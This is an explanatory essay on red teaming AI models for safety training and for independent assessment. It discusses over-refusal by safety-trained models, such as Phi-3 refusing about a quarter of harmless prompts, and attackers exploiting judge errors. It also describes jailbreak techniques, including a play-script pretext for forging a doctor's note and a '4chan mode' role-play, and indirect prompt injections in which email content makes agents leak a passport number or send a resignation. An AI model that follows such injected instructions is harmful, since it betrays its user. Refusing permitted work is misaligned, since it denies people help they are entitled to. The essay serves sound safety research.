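# Red teaming as a source of training data and as independent assessment of AI models

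## What are the two uses of red teaming, and where do they pull apart?

Red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking an AI model, or a product that contains one, to find out how it fails. The company that builds a model uses the failures to train it, so that the same attacks stop working. Regulators, customers and the public look to red teaming to learn how much harm the model could still do once the company has finished. Companies often run one exercise for both purposes, although the two require different attacks and records, and often different versions of the model.

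### Language models, safety training and findings

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Nobody writes out its behaviour as rules. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers make such a model in stages. During pre-training, the model works through an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and whenever it makes a mistake, the training procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but has no settled habit of answering questions helpfully or of refusing any. Developers instil those habits in post-training. They may train the model on examples of good answers. They may also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the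 model's answers, a second model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that score highly.

Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The model learns this from examples, and what it learns may not generalize to requests that look different from them. Bengio and colleagues note that users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

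Suppose a student asks a chatbot to forge a doctor's note to excuse them from an exam, and the chatbot refuses. A red teamer then tells it that they are writing a school play and need a realistic doctor's note because the audience will see it on a screen. The chatbot produces a complete note with a clinic's letterhead, a diagnosis and a line for the signature. The red teamer saves the conversation and marks the reply as harmful. That record is a finding, which consists of the attack, the model's response and the judgement that the response was harmful. The judgement is the least certain of the three. Another reviewer might fairly object that a stage prop hurts nobody, in which case there would be no finding.

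### Red teaming to repair the model

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, describes red teaming as probing a model for harmful outputs, by hand or automatically, and "then updating the model to avoid such outputs". Under this definition, red teaming isn't finished until the model has been updated.

Other definitions leave out repair. The 2023 US executive order on AI describes red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", wording that *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) criticises as vague. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) agrees with Anthropic, arguing that an organisation must track what its red team finds, fix what matters most and check that the fixes cause no new problems, and that without this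 loop the exercise is merely a performance. That is hard to dispute for a company testing its own product, since finding failures protects no one unless somebody acts on them. It is less convincing for a government testing body, which cannot change the model and may have done its whole job once it has reported its findings.

The usual repair is adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks that worked against it, or against a similar model, so that they stop working. Developers now automate much of this. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against an automated attacker that Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe in *GPT-Red*. A team led from Shanghai AI Laboratory has also automated the search for the repair. The system presented in *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs several attack methods against the current model and keeps the attacks that drew an unsafe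 response. It tests ways of training on them in small pilot runs, then trains in full with the most promising ones. It picks the version with the largest safety gain among those that still follow instructions and do not refuse too many harmless requests, and attacks that version in the next round.

Zheng and colleagues built the loop because safety training that worked for one checkpoint (a saved version of a model) may not carry over to the next, so the attacks have to be repeated whenever the model changes.

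### Red teaming to measure what is left

The other use of red teaming is to show someone else how much risk remains after the developer has fixed the known failures and put the safeguards in place. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out one procedure for assessing this residual risk. The testers start with the developer's argument that the safeguards are adequate, identify the assumptions it rests on, and look for cases where those assumptions fail.

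*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) gives a fuller version, in which an imaginary developer wants to show that the expected harm from an AI assistant stays below a set threshold. Experts on the likely attackers write a representative set of harmful requests. Red team members then try to get the assistant to fulfil them, and the developer plots each member's hours against the number of requests fulfilled. The developer adjusts these curves for safeguards that the red team did not face, such as account bans, and extends them into a trend. This gives an estimate of how much work the safeguards create for someone who wants harmful answers, and no step in the process changes the model.

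Most reports give a simpler figure, the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks judged to have produced the unwanted behaviour. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that such a rate needs a threat model, which is a statement of who attacks and with what goals, knowledge and resources. They formally define a threat model as a criterion for success, a probability distribution over the harmful things attackers might ask for, and the conditions under which attackers work. Once these are specified, the observed rate estimates the probability that an attack succeeds when its goal is drawn from that distribution and the attacker works under those conditions.

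An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of tries allowed. Suppose the stage-play trick works on 3% of tries, and that each try is independent of the others. Against the same model, someone who tries once has a 3% chance of getting a forged note, while someone who can try fifty times has a probability of 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%, of getting at least one. An adaptive attacker, who studies the current defence and changes method to defeat it, may need far fewer tries.

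### One finding on two paths

The forged note can now be used as training data or as evidence in an assessment. For training, the developer pairs the attack with a better reply, perhaps one that helps with the scene and offers a note nobody could mistake for a real one. A single example teaches the model little beyond that case, so the developer also wants variations, such as the stage-play trick applied to a reference letter or a parking permit, and the doctor's note requested under some other pretext. The training set also needs harmless requests that resemble the attack, such as a playwright asking only for dialogue for a waiting-room scene. Without them, the model may learn to refuse anything that mentions a play. One of the training methods available to Zheng and colleagues' system pairs harmful requests with harmless ones of similar form. Once the retrained model refuses the attack,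 the finding has served its purpose as training data.

In a report, the same finding might be one of 12 successes in 400 attempts. The reader also needs to know about the 388 failures to work out the success rate, but a system that trains only on successful attacks doesn't need them. The reader also needs to know how the testers chose their attempts, how long they had, who judged the replies and which checkpoint they attacked.

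Suppose the developer then trains the model on the 12 successes in the report and runs all 400 attempts again, and the count falls to zero. The model may have learned not to forge documents, or it may only have learned to recognise those 12 conversations. To find out which, the developer needs a held-out set, meaning test material kept away from both training and decisions about training. Zheng and colleagues keep a validation set out of the training data, but they rank candidate versions by their scores on it, so the winner is chosen partly for how it handles those particular prompts. Their separate tests, with attack methods that played no part in training, are therefore more informative.

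### What a developer needs and what an assessor needs

A developer collecting training data wants many successful attacks, as varied as possible. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people, mostly academics, who make or reuse red-teaming datasets. Twenty of them thought of the work as a search through a vast space of possible prompts. They judged a dataset by its attack success rate, how much of the space it covered and its diversity, since a thousand prompts that differ by a few words add little.

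An assessor who collected attacks this way would get a rate that mostly reflected the red team's ingenuity. If nine out of ten real attackers would use the same crude trick, nine-tenths of the sample should use it too. Where one success could be catastrophic, the assessor may care only about the most skilled attackers, but the sample still has to represent those attackers. Human red teams unintentionally depart from such a sample. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2024, crowdsourced teams working under time pressure typically stayed with the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce, and may have left harder ones untested.

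Even the wording of the instructions affects the result. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave an otherwise unchanged automated attacker 45 different sets of instructions and launched 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm. A developer can use this to get more findings with little extra effort, but for an assessor it means that the measured success rate partly depends on how the instructions were written. The attackers were language models, so the size of the effect in human teams is still uncertain.

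The conflict is more fundamental than sampling, because an attack can be excellent training material and worthless as evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers how far a result should shift someone's belief about whether a model is acceptably safe. If an attack campaign succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models, a failed run gives no evidence about which kind of model was tested. The campaign would still be valuable to a developer, since nearly every run yields something to train on. If the campaign instead succeeded 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% against safe ones, a single failed run would provide about as much evidence as 4,400 ordinary test prompts without a harmful answer, when those prompts are used to judge whether a model fails on 0.1% of prompts or 0.05%. Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the point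 and did not measure them.

The same calculation shows how much evidence a clean result provides. Let the higher failure rate be *p* and the lower one *s*. After *n* independent prompts with no failures, the odds in favour of the higher rate are multiplied by ((1 − *p*)/(1 − *s*))ⁿ. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, 458 clean prompts cut the odds to a tenth of what they were. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, even 520 clean prompts leave them at 77%. Besides an adequate sample size, Kaur requires that the test prompts resemble those the model will receive in use, and that good results extend beyond the particular prompts tested. A developer who has found a real failure can start fixing it without meeting any of these conditions.

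The two uses also call for testing at different times. Findings help a developer most while there is still time to retrain the model. An assessor wants to test the final checkpoint, with the same filters and account rules that the public will get, because results from an earlier version may not apply to the released one. But testing only the final version leaves little time to fix any problems found.

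The two uses also have different readers. The developer's engineers need the red-teaming conversations themselves and can do without a statistic. An outsider deciding whether to buy, permit or trust the model needs a number and a way to interpret it, and may never see the conversations. Feffer and colleagues found in 2024 that the organisers of only three of the six exercises they studied had published specific examples of harmful behaviour.

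European law nevertheless combines both uses in one obligation. Under *Article 55* of the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must carry out and document adversarial testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". Regulators can read the documentation, and the developer repairs the problems that the testing finds. Under *Recital 114*, the testing may be done internally or by independent outsiders.

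The two uses were combined before the law existed. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues set out to "simultaneously discover, measure, and attempt to reduce" harmful outputs. They gathered nearly 39,000 attacks from crowdworkers and used them both to train safer models and to compare how hard different models were to break.

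## How did crowdworkers' attacks become harmlessness training data?

Anthropic's researchers began collecting attacks in late 2021. By then, a group at Facebook had been paying people to attack language systems for more than two years, and had trained models on the attacks they found. Facebook used the attacks to train a filter that ran alongside the chatbot, whereas Anthropic used them to train a model that scores replies, then used the scores to train the chatbot itself. By 2023 Facebook, now called Meta, was also using Anthropic's method, and was counting how many successful attacks its testers could produce in an hour.

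### Attacks that trained a filter

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier, a model that sorts messages into offensive and safe, on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They then asked crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, for messages that the workers found offensive but the classifier marked as safe. After collecting 1,000 of these, the researchers retrained the classifier on them and asked the workers to attack the new version. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one.

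Workers could earn up to five points in a session, with two tries at each point. Their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The researchers then asked workers to write the next line of a conversation instead of a standalone message, and the average rose to 2.89, even though workers faced the best classifier so far. When someone in one conversation said they loved to read, a worker replied that reading the menu doesn't count. The reply contains no offensive words, so a classifier that sees only the reply has little evidence that it is an insult.

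The researchers also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to beat. About 18% of these contained profanity, compared with 2.6% of the first round of attacks and 1.2% of the third. On test messages from all three rounds of attack, a classifier trained on the attacks scored 67.6 out of 100, and one trained on the ordinary offensive messages scored 41.8. (The score, called F1, combines the share of offensive messages caught with the share of flagged messages that were actually offensive.) The original classifier scored zero because the workers had kept only messages that it missed. Training on the attacks also lowered the score on ordinary Wikipedia comments from 83.3 to 78.0.

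A year later, in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) made chatbots the target. They had crowdworkers hold 14-turn conversations with several chatbots and try to goad them into unsafe replies. Each worker marked the chatbot's replies as safe or unsafe, and three other people checked the labels. The resulting Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset has 5,784 conversations.

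Xu and colleagues used most of the dataset to train a classifier that checked both sides of the conversation for unsafe content. When it detected any, the chatbot changed the subject to a harmless topic such as paddleboarding. They tested this on 180 adversarial conversations held out of training, and human judges rated the replies. Without a classifier, the chatbot gave safe replies 55% of the time. A classifier trained on older data raised this to 87.2%, and adding the new attacks to its training data raised it to 94.4%. The last gain is probably somewhat inflated, because the test conversations came from the same collection exercise as the new training data.

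The researchers insisted on human judges because they warned that when the same classifier filters a chatbot's replies and grades them, the system "will appear to be perfect". They also pointed out that anyone who has a released model can remove a separate filter. To address this, they used a classifier to find unsafe examples in the chatbot's training data and replaced the responses with changes of subject. Anthropic used the crowd's judgements more directly in training its model.

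### Anthropic's red team

Ganguli and colleagues describe how Anthropic collected the crowdworkers' attacks and what it learned from them. The companion paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), explains the training.

The red team was 324 crowdworkers in the United States, most of them from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They made 38,961 attacks between November 2021 and June 2022. For each attack, a worker wrote a short description of the plan, then opened a conversation with a model described in the instructions as an AI assistant and tried to get it to misbehave. Workers were given some suggested topics and asked to keep to one topic per attack and avoid obvious profanity. The instructions did not define "harmful", so workers decided for themselves what counted.

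At every turn the assistant produced two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. The conversation continued from there, usually for no more than four turns. Ganguli and colleagues had two reasons for this design. A language model's replies vary between attempts, so showing two gave the worker twice as many chances to catch a harmful one. Each choice also produced a pair of replies labelled by which was more harmful. At the end the worker rated the success of the whole attack from 0 to 4.

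Workers talked to twelve different models without knowing which one they were talking to. There were four types of model, each in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. The researchers gave the plain model one example conversation to show it the format, and gave the prompted model 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The other two types relied on the scoring model, which was trained on the crowdworkers' data, so the researchers could build them only after collecting many of the attacks.

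The prompted model with 52 billion parameters received 17,739 attacks, or 46% of the total, because its conversations supplied the training data for the scoring model. The other eleven models each received about 1,150 to 3,100, enough to compare them with one another.

### From a choice to a score

The scoring model is the harmlessness preference model. It takes a conversation up to the end of a reply and produces one number, which should be higher when the reply is less harmful. The model learns to produce this number from the pairs, since no worker ever gave a reply such a number.

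*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an earlier Anthropic paper, gives the rule for doing this. Let *g* be the score of the better reply in a pair and *b* the score of the worse one. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = ln(1 + e^(*b* − *g*)).

The same two scores also give the probability that a person would prefer the better reply:

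*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *g*)).

The loss is therefore −ln *P*, which is small when the preference model gave a high probability to the choice the person made.

In the example of the student who wants a forged doctor's note, the assistant produces two replies, a refusal and a finished note, and the red teamer picks the note as the more harmful. Suppose the preference model currently scores the refusal at 0.4 and the note at −0.6. The gap is 1, and e^(−1) is about 0.37, so the probability *P* is 1/1.37, or 0.73, and the loss is ln 1.37, or 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would drop to 0.27 and the loss would rise to 1.31. Training adjusts the weights to raise the less harmful reply's score relative to the other's, and the strength of the adjustment is proportional to 1 − *P*. This factor is 0.73 for a pair that the preference model has backwards by one point, and 0.27 for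 a pair that it has right by one point.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change any probability or loss. A score of zero therefore does not mark the border between harmful and harmless, and a good average score means only that people would probably find these replies less harmful than some others.

Bai and colleagues count about 42,000 red-teaming comparisons from the 52-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning. They left out pairs in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference. A chatbot can get an excellent harmlessness score by refusing everything, so they also needed comparisons in which workers asked for ordinary help and chose the more helpful reply. A preference model trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. Anthropic therefore trained its preference models on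 both kinds, although Ganguli and colleagues call the output a harmlessness score for simplicity.

### Two ways to use the score

The simpler method, which Anthropic called rejection sampling (also known as best-of-16 selection), needs no further training of the chatbot. For each turn, the prompted model writes 16 replies, the preference model ranks them, and the red teamer sees only the two with the best scores. Generating the extra replies takes more computation on every turn.

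RLHF puts the expense into training instead, where the preference model's scores serve as the reward for the chatbot's replies. Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from the collected conversations and another 369,000 that a language model had written in imitation of human ones. They subtracted a small penalty from the score when the chatbot drifted away from its original behaviour:

reward = preference score − 0.001 × *D*,

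where *D* (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the chatbot's probabilities for possible replies have moved from where they started. With such a small multiplier, Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

A worker's choice between a refusal and a forged note slightly changes the preference model, whose scores are then used to train the chatbot. The crowd's attacks therefore shape the chatbot itself, and the finished version needs no filter. But the chatbot learns from the preference model's predictions of what workers would choose, so it can learn to exploit any errors in those predictions.

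### The cost of choosing the worse reply

Asking workers to choose the more harmful reply worked well for finding failures, but the resulting data was poor for teaching good behaviour. Each conversation continued from the chosen reply, so it tended to become more harmful. Bai and colleagues did this deliberately, so that workers could trick the models as thoroughly as possible. But beyond the first turn, the data showed little of what a very good answer to a harmful request looks like, so it mostly taught the model what to avoid.

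Models trained on such data most easily learn to refuse. Earlier in the project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues would have preferred a model that acted like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it. They partly achieved this by including more helpfulness prompts in the training. For future work, they recommended that workers choose the better reply, but in early trials some workers found it confusing to provoke a harmful reply and then choose the least harmful one, and they made mistakes.

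Anthropic also did not train for harmlessness by repeatedly collecting attacks on the latest model and retraining on them, as Dinan and colleagues had done. During the last phase of the project, Bai and colleagues retrained their models about once a week on new comparisons, but all 22,000 of those comparisons were about helpfulness. The red-teaming data came from the model before RLHF, except for some 2,000 comparisons gathered with best-of-16 selection. Workers attacked the RLHF models nearly 8,000 times, but Anthropic used those attacks to measure the models.

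### Results by two yardsticks

Ganguli and colleagues measured the success of an attack in two ways. Workers rated their own success at the end of each conversation. The researchers also had the preference model score each of the assistant's replies, and they used the lowest score for the whole conversation.

RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, according to the preference model's scores, but the other three types showed no trend with size. Best-of-16 selection gave the best scores overall, and RLHF matched it at 52 billion parameters. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type of model. Best-of-16 models were again the hardest to attack, though the researchers thought this was partly because those models gave evasive answers.

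Both measures showed little difference between the plain and the prompted models. This surprised the researchers, because the 14 example conversations had reduced toxic output in earlier tests with a fixed list of prompts. They suggested that those prompts were less adversarial than the attacks of a person who could try one thing after another.

The abstract reports that RLHF models become "increasingly difficult to red team as they scale". That result rests on the preference model's score alone, and the preference model was also the training target. RLHF had adjusted the chatbot's weights specifically to raise this score. A footnote concedes the point, noting that the RLHF model is "explicitly trained" to maximise harmlessness and that its scores are therefore what one would expect "by design". (The footnote calls the expected scores low, but on the paper's scale they should be high.)

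Best-of-16 selection has the same problem, and it is easier to calculate. If a preference model's scores were pure noise, unrelated to harm, and followed a bell curve, the two highest of 16 would on average lie about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The selected replies would look much safer by that score but be no less harmful. Anthropic's preference model was far better than noise, but some part of any improvement measured this way comes from the selection itself, and the size of that part can't be determined from the score alone.

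There is another reason to doubt the trend with size. Ganguli and colleagues trained each RLHF chatbot against a preference model of the same size. In the companion paper, chatbots trained against small preference models eventually got poor scores from the largest preference model. If one large preference model scored all the attacks, the largest chatbot would have had an advantage because it was trained against that same model.

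Bai and colleagues looked for this kind of error by splitting their comparisons into two halves and training a separate preference model on each. They then trained a chatbot to score well on the first model and also scored it with the second. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model's were higher. The second model's scores are a fairer measure, though not an independent one, because it was trained on data from the same crowdworkers and may have the same weaknesses.

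There is better evidence that the training helped. Bai and colleagues also had crowdworkers talk to two models at once and choose the reply they preferred at each turn. In these comparisons, models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were much less harmful than models trained on helpfulness alone. People made these judgements directly, so they didn't depend on the preference model's scores. It is therefore reasonable to believe that the crowdworkers' attacks made the chatbot safer, at least against similar attacks, but it is much less certain how the benefit changes with model size.

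None of the models was completely safe. Even where the average score was good, the distribution still had a tail of very harmful replies.

### How reliable was the crowd?

Human ratings avoid the circularity, but raters often disagree about how successful an attack was. Ganguli and colleagues took 500 attacks on the prompted model and 500 on the RLHF model, both with 52 billion parameters, and had three other people rate the success of each. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Among the attacker and the three reviewers, kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker.

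If 35% of attacks count as successes, which is about the share that workers reported across the whole dataset, a kappa of 0.49 means that two raters agree on about 77% of attacks, compared with 55% by chance. Bai and colleagues found similarly limited agreement on comparisons between replies. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

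This disagreement harms measurement more than training, because errors in judging a single attack are not averaged out. In training, if the errors are random, they largely cancel over tens of thousands of comparisons, and the preference model can still learn what most workers consider harmful. The model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did.

Habits shared by many attacks don't average out, and a few people's habits strongly influenced this dataset. About 50 of the 324 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so they earned more per hour by working quickly. Some used a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another and changing the first letter each time, which produced many attacks but very little new information. The researchers used a statistical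 model that accounted for each worker's ability to check whether particularly busy or skilful workers had distorted the comparison between models. Their main results held, but this check can't make up for attacks that nobody made.

Anthropic's staff knew of some kinds of attack that were missing from the published dataset. When they attacked the RLHF model informally, it would play a malevolent character on request. For example, when told to enter "4chan mode", it produced the kind of text found on 4chan, a notoriously offensive web forum. The dataset contained no attacks of this type. The researchers also saw no attempts to get harmful computer code, although the models' training data included a good deal of Python. And when a worker did get instructions for building a bomb, nobody knew whether that worker could tell if the instructions would work.

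The role-play attack needed no expertise, yet hundreds of people working for months had not produced it. A preference model trained on their choices therefore had no examples showing that a role-play was dangerous, and an attack success rate calculated from their attempts would not have included the attack.

Human labels were also expensive. Ganguli and colleagues put the crowdworkers' pay alone at at least $60,000. By December 2022, Anthropic was trying to replace the harmlessness labels with feedback from an AI model. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes this attempt and uses models trained on human comparisons as a benchmark.

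### Llama 2 and violations per hour

Meta trained the safety preference model described in *Llama 2* (2023) on its own comparisons and on 43,966 harmlessness comparisons that Anthropic had published. Meta collected its own comparisons differently. Its annotators wrote a prompt that they expected to draw an unsafe reply, then chose the safest of several replies, which is close to what Bai and colleagues had recommended.

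Meta's researchers were also wary of using a preference model to evaluate a chatbot it had helped train. They cited Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They therefore scored the chatbot with a second, more general preference model as well, and saw no sign that the two models' scores were diverging. They also had GPT-4 compare the chatbot's replies with ChatGPT's. The latest Llama 2 model still did better than ChatGPT, but by a smaller margin than when Meta's own preference models were the judges.

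Meta assembled more than 350 people for red teaming, including employees, contractors and specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, election fraud and law. They worked in subteams, each focused on a type of harm or method of attack. After each exercise, the researchers used the conversations to fine-tune the chatbot and train the preference model. The red team then attacked the new version, which supplied the next round of training data, and this cycle continued for several months.

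To follow progress, the researchers counted the prompts that drew a violating reply, per person per hour. For the version with 7 billion parameters, the count fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. A tester who had needed about 33 minutes for each success now needed about 2 hours and 13 minutes. (*Llama 2* calls this quantity "robustness", although a lower number is better.)

This count is more convincing than a preference model's score, because people had to find new ways into a model that had already learned from their old ones. It also reflects how much work a successful attack takes, which matters to an attacker. But the count depends on the testers as well as the model. Xu and colleagues had found that crowdworkers became better at provoking chatbots with practice. If Meta's testers did too, the real improvement would be larger than Meta's figures suggest, though it would be smaller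 if they were tired or short of ideas. Dinan and colleagues had seen their workers' scores fall for three rounds and then jump as soon as the task allowed a new kind of attack. Meta's testers sometimes wrote in other languages, but they only tried to get harmful output in English. *Llama 2* gives the hourly figures for the 7-billion-parameter model as an example, but not the number of hours of testing they are based on.

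The researchers also tested each new release candidate with the prompts that had succeeded in earlier exercises, and on average 90% no longer worked. Because the conversations from those exercises had gone into training, this figure mainly shows how well training had fixed known weaknesses. Meta continued to use its red-teaming findings for both training and assessment. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes using them in the safety training data and in the benchmarks, the standard tests that the researchers used to judge their models.

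## How do developers train on attack findings today?

Even a red team of 350 people, like Meta's for Llama 2, can supply only a limited amount of training data, so developers now have language models write most of the attacks. The idea goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which used one language model to write test questions for another, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A classifier trained to recognise offensive text found tens of thousands of offensive replies. With different instructions, the attacking model also exposed other failures. For instance, the chatbot sometimes gave out people's phone numbers as its own contact details or repeated private text from its training data.

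Developers have since connected this kind of search to training. In outline, the loop works like this:

1. An attacker model receives a goal, such as getting a chatbot to forge a doctor's note, and writes an attack. It may try several versions on the target before settling on one.
2. A judge decides whether the target's response counts as a failure. The judge is usually another language model, but an ordinary program is enough when the test is simple, such as whether a secret number appears in the reply.
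3. The successful attacks go into the training set. The developer can pair each one with a good response for the target to imitate, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards the target whenever it resists.
4. The developer retrains the target, usually mixing the attacks with ordinary tasks so that it stays useful.
5. The attacker runs again on the new version, and whatever still works supplies the next round.

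The judge needs to be accurate because its mistakes become training data. Wallace and colleagues describe a test in which the target model was told never to use emojis, symbols or pictograms. An attacker model succeeded by asking for a reply in Chinese, because the judging program counted Chinese characters as a violation. The reply was harmless, but a developer who trained on that "success" might teach the model to avoid Chinese. Wallace and colleagues report that their attacker models commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this.

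### Microsoft's break-fix cycle

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes an early version of the loop in which people still did much of the work. Phi-3 is a family of small language models from Microsoft. The training team assembled safety data, trained on it, and used standard tests to choose candidates for release. A separate red team attacked the candidates, and the training team used the red team's reports to build data for the next round. Microsoft called this a "break-fix" cycle and repeated it several times.

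The training team also reused public datasets, including Anthropic's, and had GPT-4 write new replies for some of them. The new replies helped make up for the shortage of good answers in Anthropic's red-teaming data.

The red team imitated two kinds of attacker. The "low-skilled" attacker asked directly for harmful content, and GPT-4 played this role in longer conversations. The "intermediate" attacker used simple encodings and publicly known jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). Neither was an expert with time to study the model. Software did most of this testing, while people checked its scoring and manually ran attacks that began innocently and escalated.

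After several rounds, the models produced on average 75% less harmful content in response to a set of the red team's prompts. Like Meta's retests of old prompts on Llama 2, this result mainly shows that the repairs worked. A later model in the family, Phi-3.5-MoE, still produced violent and sexual content when testers drew it into role-play over several turns.

The repairs may also have made the models too cautious. On a public test called XSTest, Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the harmful prompts but also 26.4% of the harmless ones. The Llama 3 model that Microsoft tested for comparison refused 81.5% of the harmful prompts and 2.4% of the harmless ones.

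### What Google trained Gemini on

By 2025, the main published examples of the loop involved agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. An agent reads a lot of text that its user did not write. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that text and hopes the agent will follow them. The user is the victim, unlike the student who asks a chatbot for a forged note.

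*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) explains how Google DeepMind trained its Gemini models to resist these attacks. In a typical test, the user has mentioned a passport number earlier in the conversation and asks Gemini to summarise the latest email. The email comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to send the passport number to the attacker's address. Gemini should write the summary and ignore the instruction.

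The researchers used three automated methods to write such instructions:

- Actor-Critic has one model propose an injection and another suggest improvements, guided by how likely the target was to comply.
- Beam Search starts with a blunt request and adds random fragments of text, keeping those that make compliance more likely.
- TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) branches out from the most promising attempts and needs to see only the target's responses.

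Gemini 2.0 without defences was easy to attack. In every setting, at least one attack method produced a single injection that worked in more than 70% of the test conversations, and a highly successful injection cost less than $10 to make.

To build the training set, the researchers generated conversations involving many tools and kinds of private information. They then gave a model examples of successful injections and had it write many thousands more. To get a correct response to each attack, they added a warning to the end of the prompt telling the model not to reveal private information, and kept the responses in which the attack failed. They used a second model to remove any response that still followed the attacker's instructions, then trained Gemini to imitate the rest. Because these responses came from the model itself, they stayed close to its usual behaviour, which reduced the risk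 of making it worse at other tasks. The researchers also used reinforcement learning, which did not need the prepared responses.

They used the resulting data to develop Gemini 2.5. To check that the model hadn't merely learned about particular tools, they included the email tool in the training data and left out the calendar tool. They then ran the three attack methods afresh against the new model. These are the success rates of the best injection that each method found for stealing a passport number:

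| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell from 89% to 42%, a drop of 47 percentage points, or slightly more than half in relative terms. Shi and colleagues call this a reduction of about 47%, which confuses percentage points with percent. Results varied widely by attack. Training nearly eliminated the attacks that relied on random text, but TAP, which writes in ordinary language, still worked almost every time on the calendar.

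Gemini 2.5 was also more capable in general, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the adversarial training. Shi and colleagues think the greater capability probably made the improvement look smaller, because a model that follows instructions well may also follow an attacker's instructions well.

They had also replayed 1,799 prompts containing old injections written against Gemini 2.0, and the attack success rate dropped from 92% to 18%. They note that without the fresh attacks they would have concluded that the model was more robust than it was.

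On the calendar task, the warning was more effective than training. TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against the untrained Gemini 2.0 with the warning, and 94.6% of the time against the trained Gemini 2.5 without it. When training and the warning were combined, TAP succeeded 6.2% of the time. But the warning tells the model not to reveal private information at all, which is a problem when a user wants it to send a passport number to an airline.

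### Retraining a product that people already use

OpenAI runs a similar loop for Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that the company trained an attacker model with reinforcement learning, so that it learned from its successes and failures. Before committing to an attack, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which works out what the Atlas agent would do and returns a full record of the agent's actions and reasoning. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again. OpenAI expects its attacker to have an advantage over outsiders, who don't see the agent's reasoning.

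In one attack it found, a malicious email sits in the user's inbox. Later, while writing an out-of-office reply at the user's request, the agent reads the email, follows its instructions and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive.

OpenAI trained a new checkpoint against attacks found in this way and released it to all Atlas users. The company also uses the findings to improve monitoring, the agent's safety instructions, and other safeguards around the model. If it sees real attackers using a new technique, it can imitate that technique in the loop and train against it too. OpenAI gives no attack success rates from before or after the update, so its account doesn't show how much safer Atlas became.

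### Training the attacker and the defender together

An attacker model that never changes soon runs out of useful attacks, because the target learns to resist them. But in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), when only the attacker was trained, it drifted towards a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, whatever topic it started from. In the same paper, self-play produced a wider range of attacks by having a single model take turns as attacker and defender and learn from both roles.

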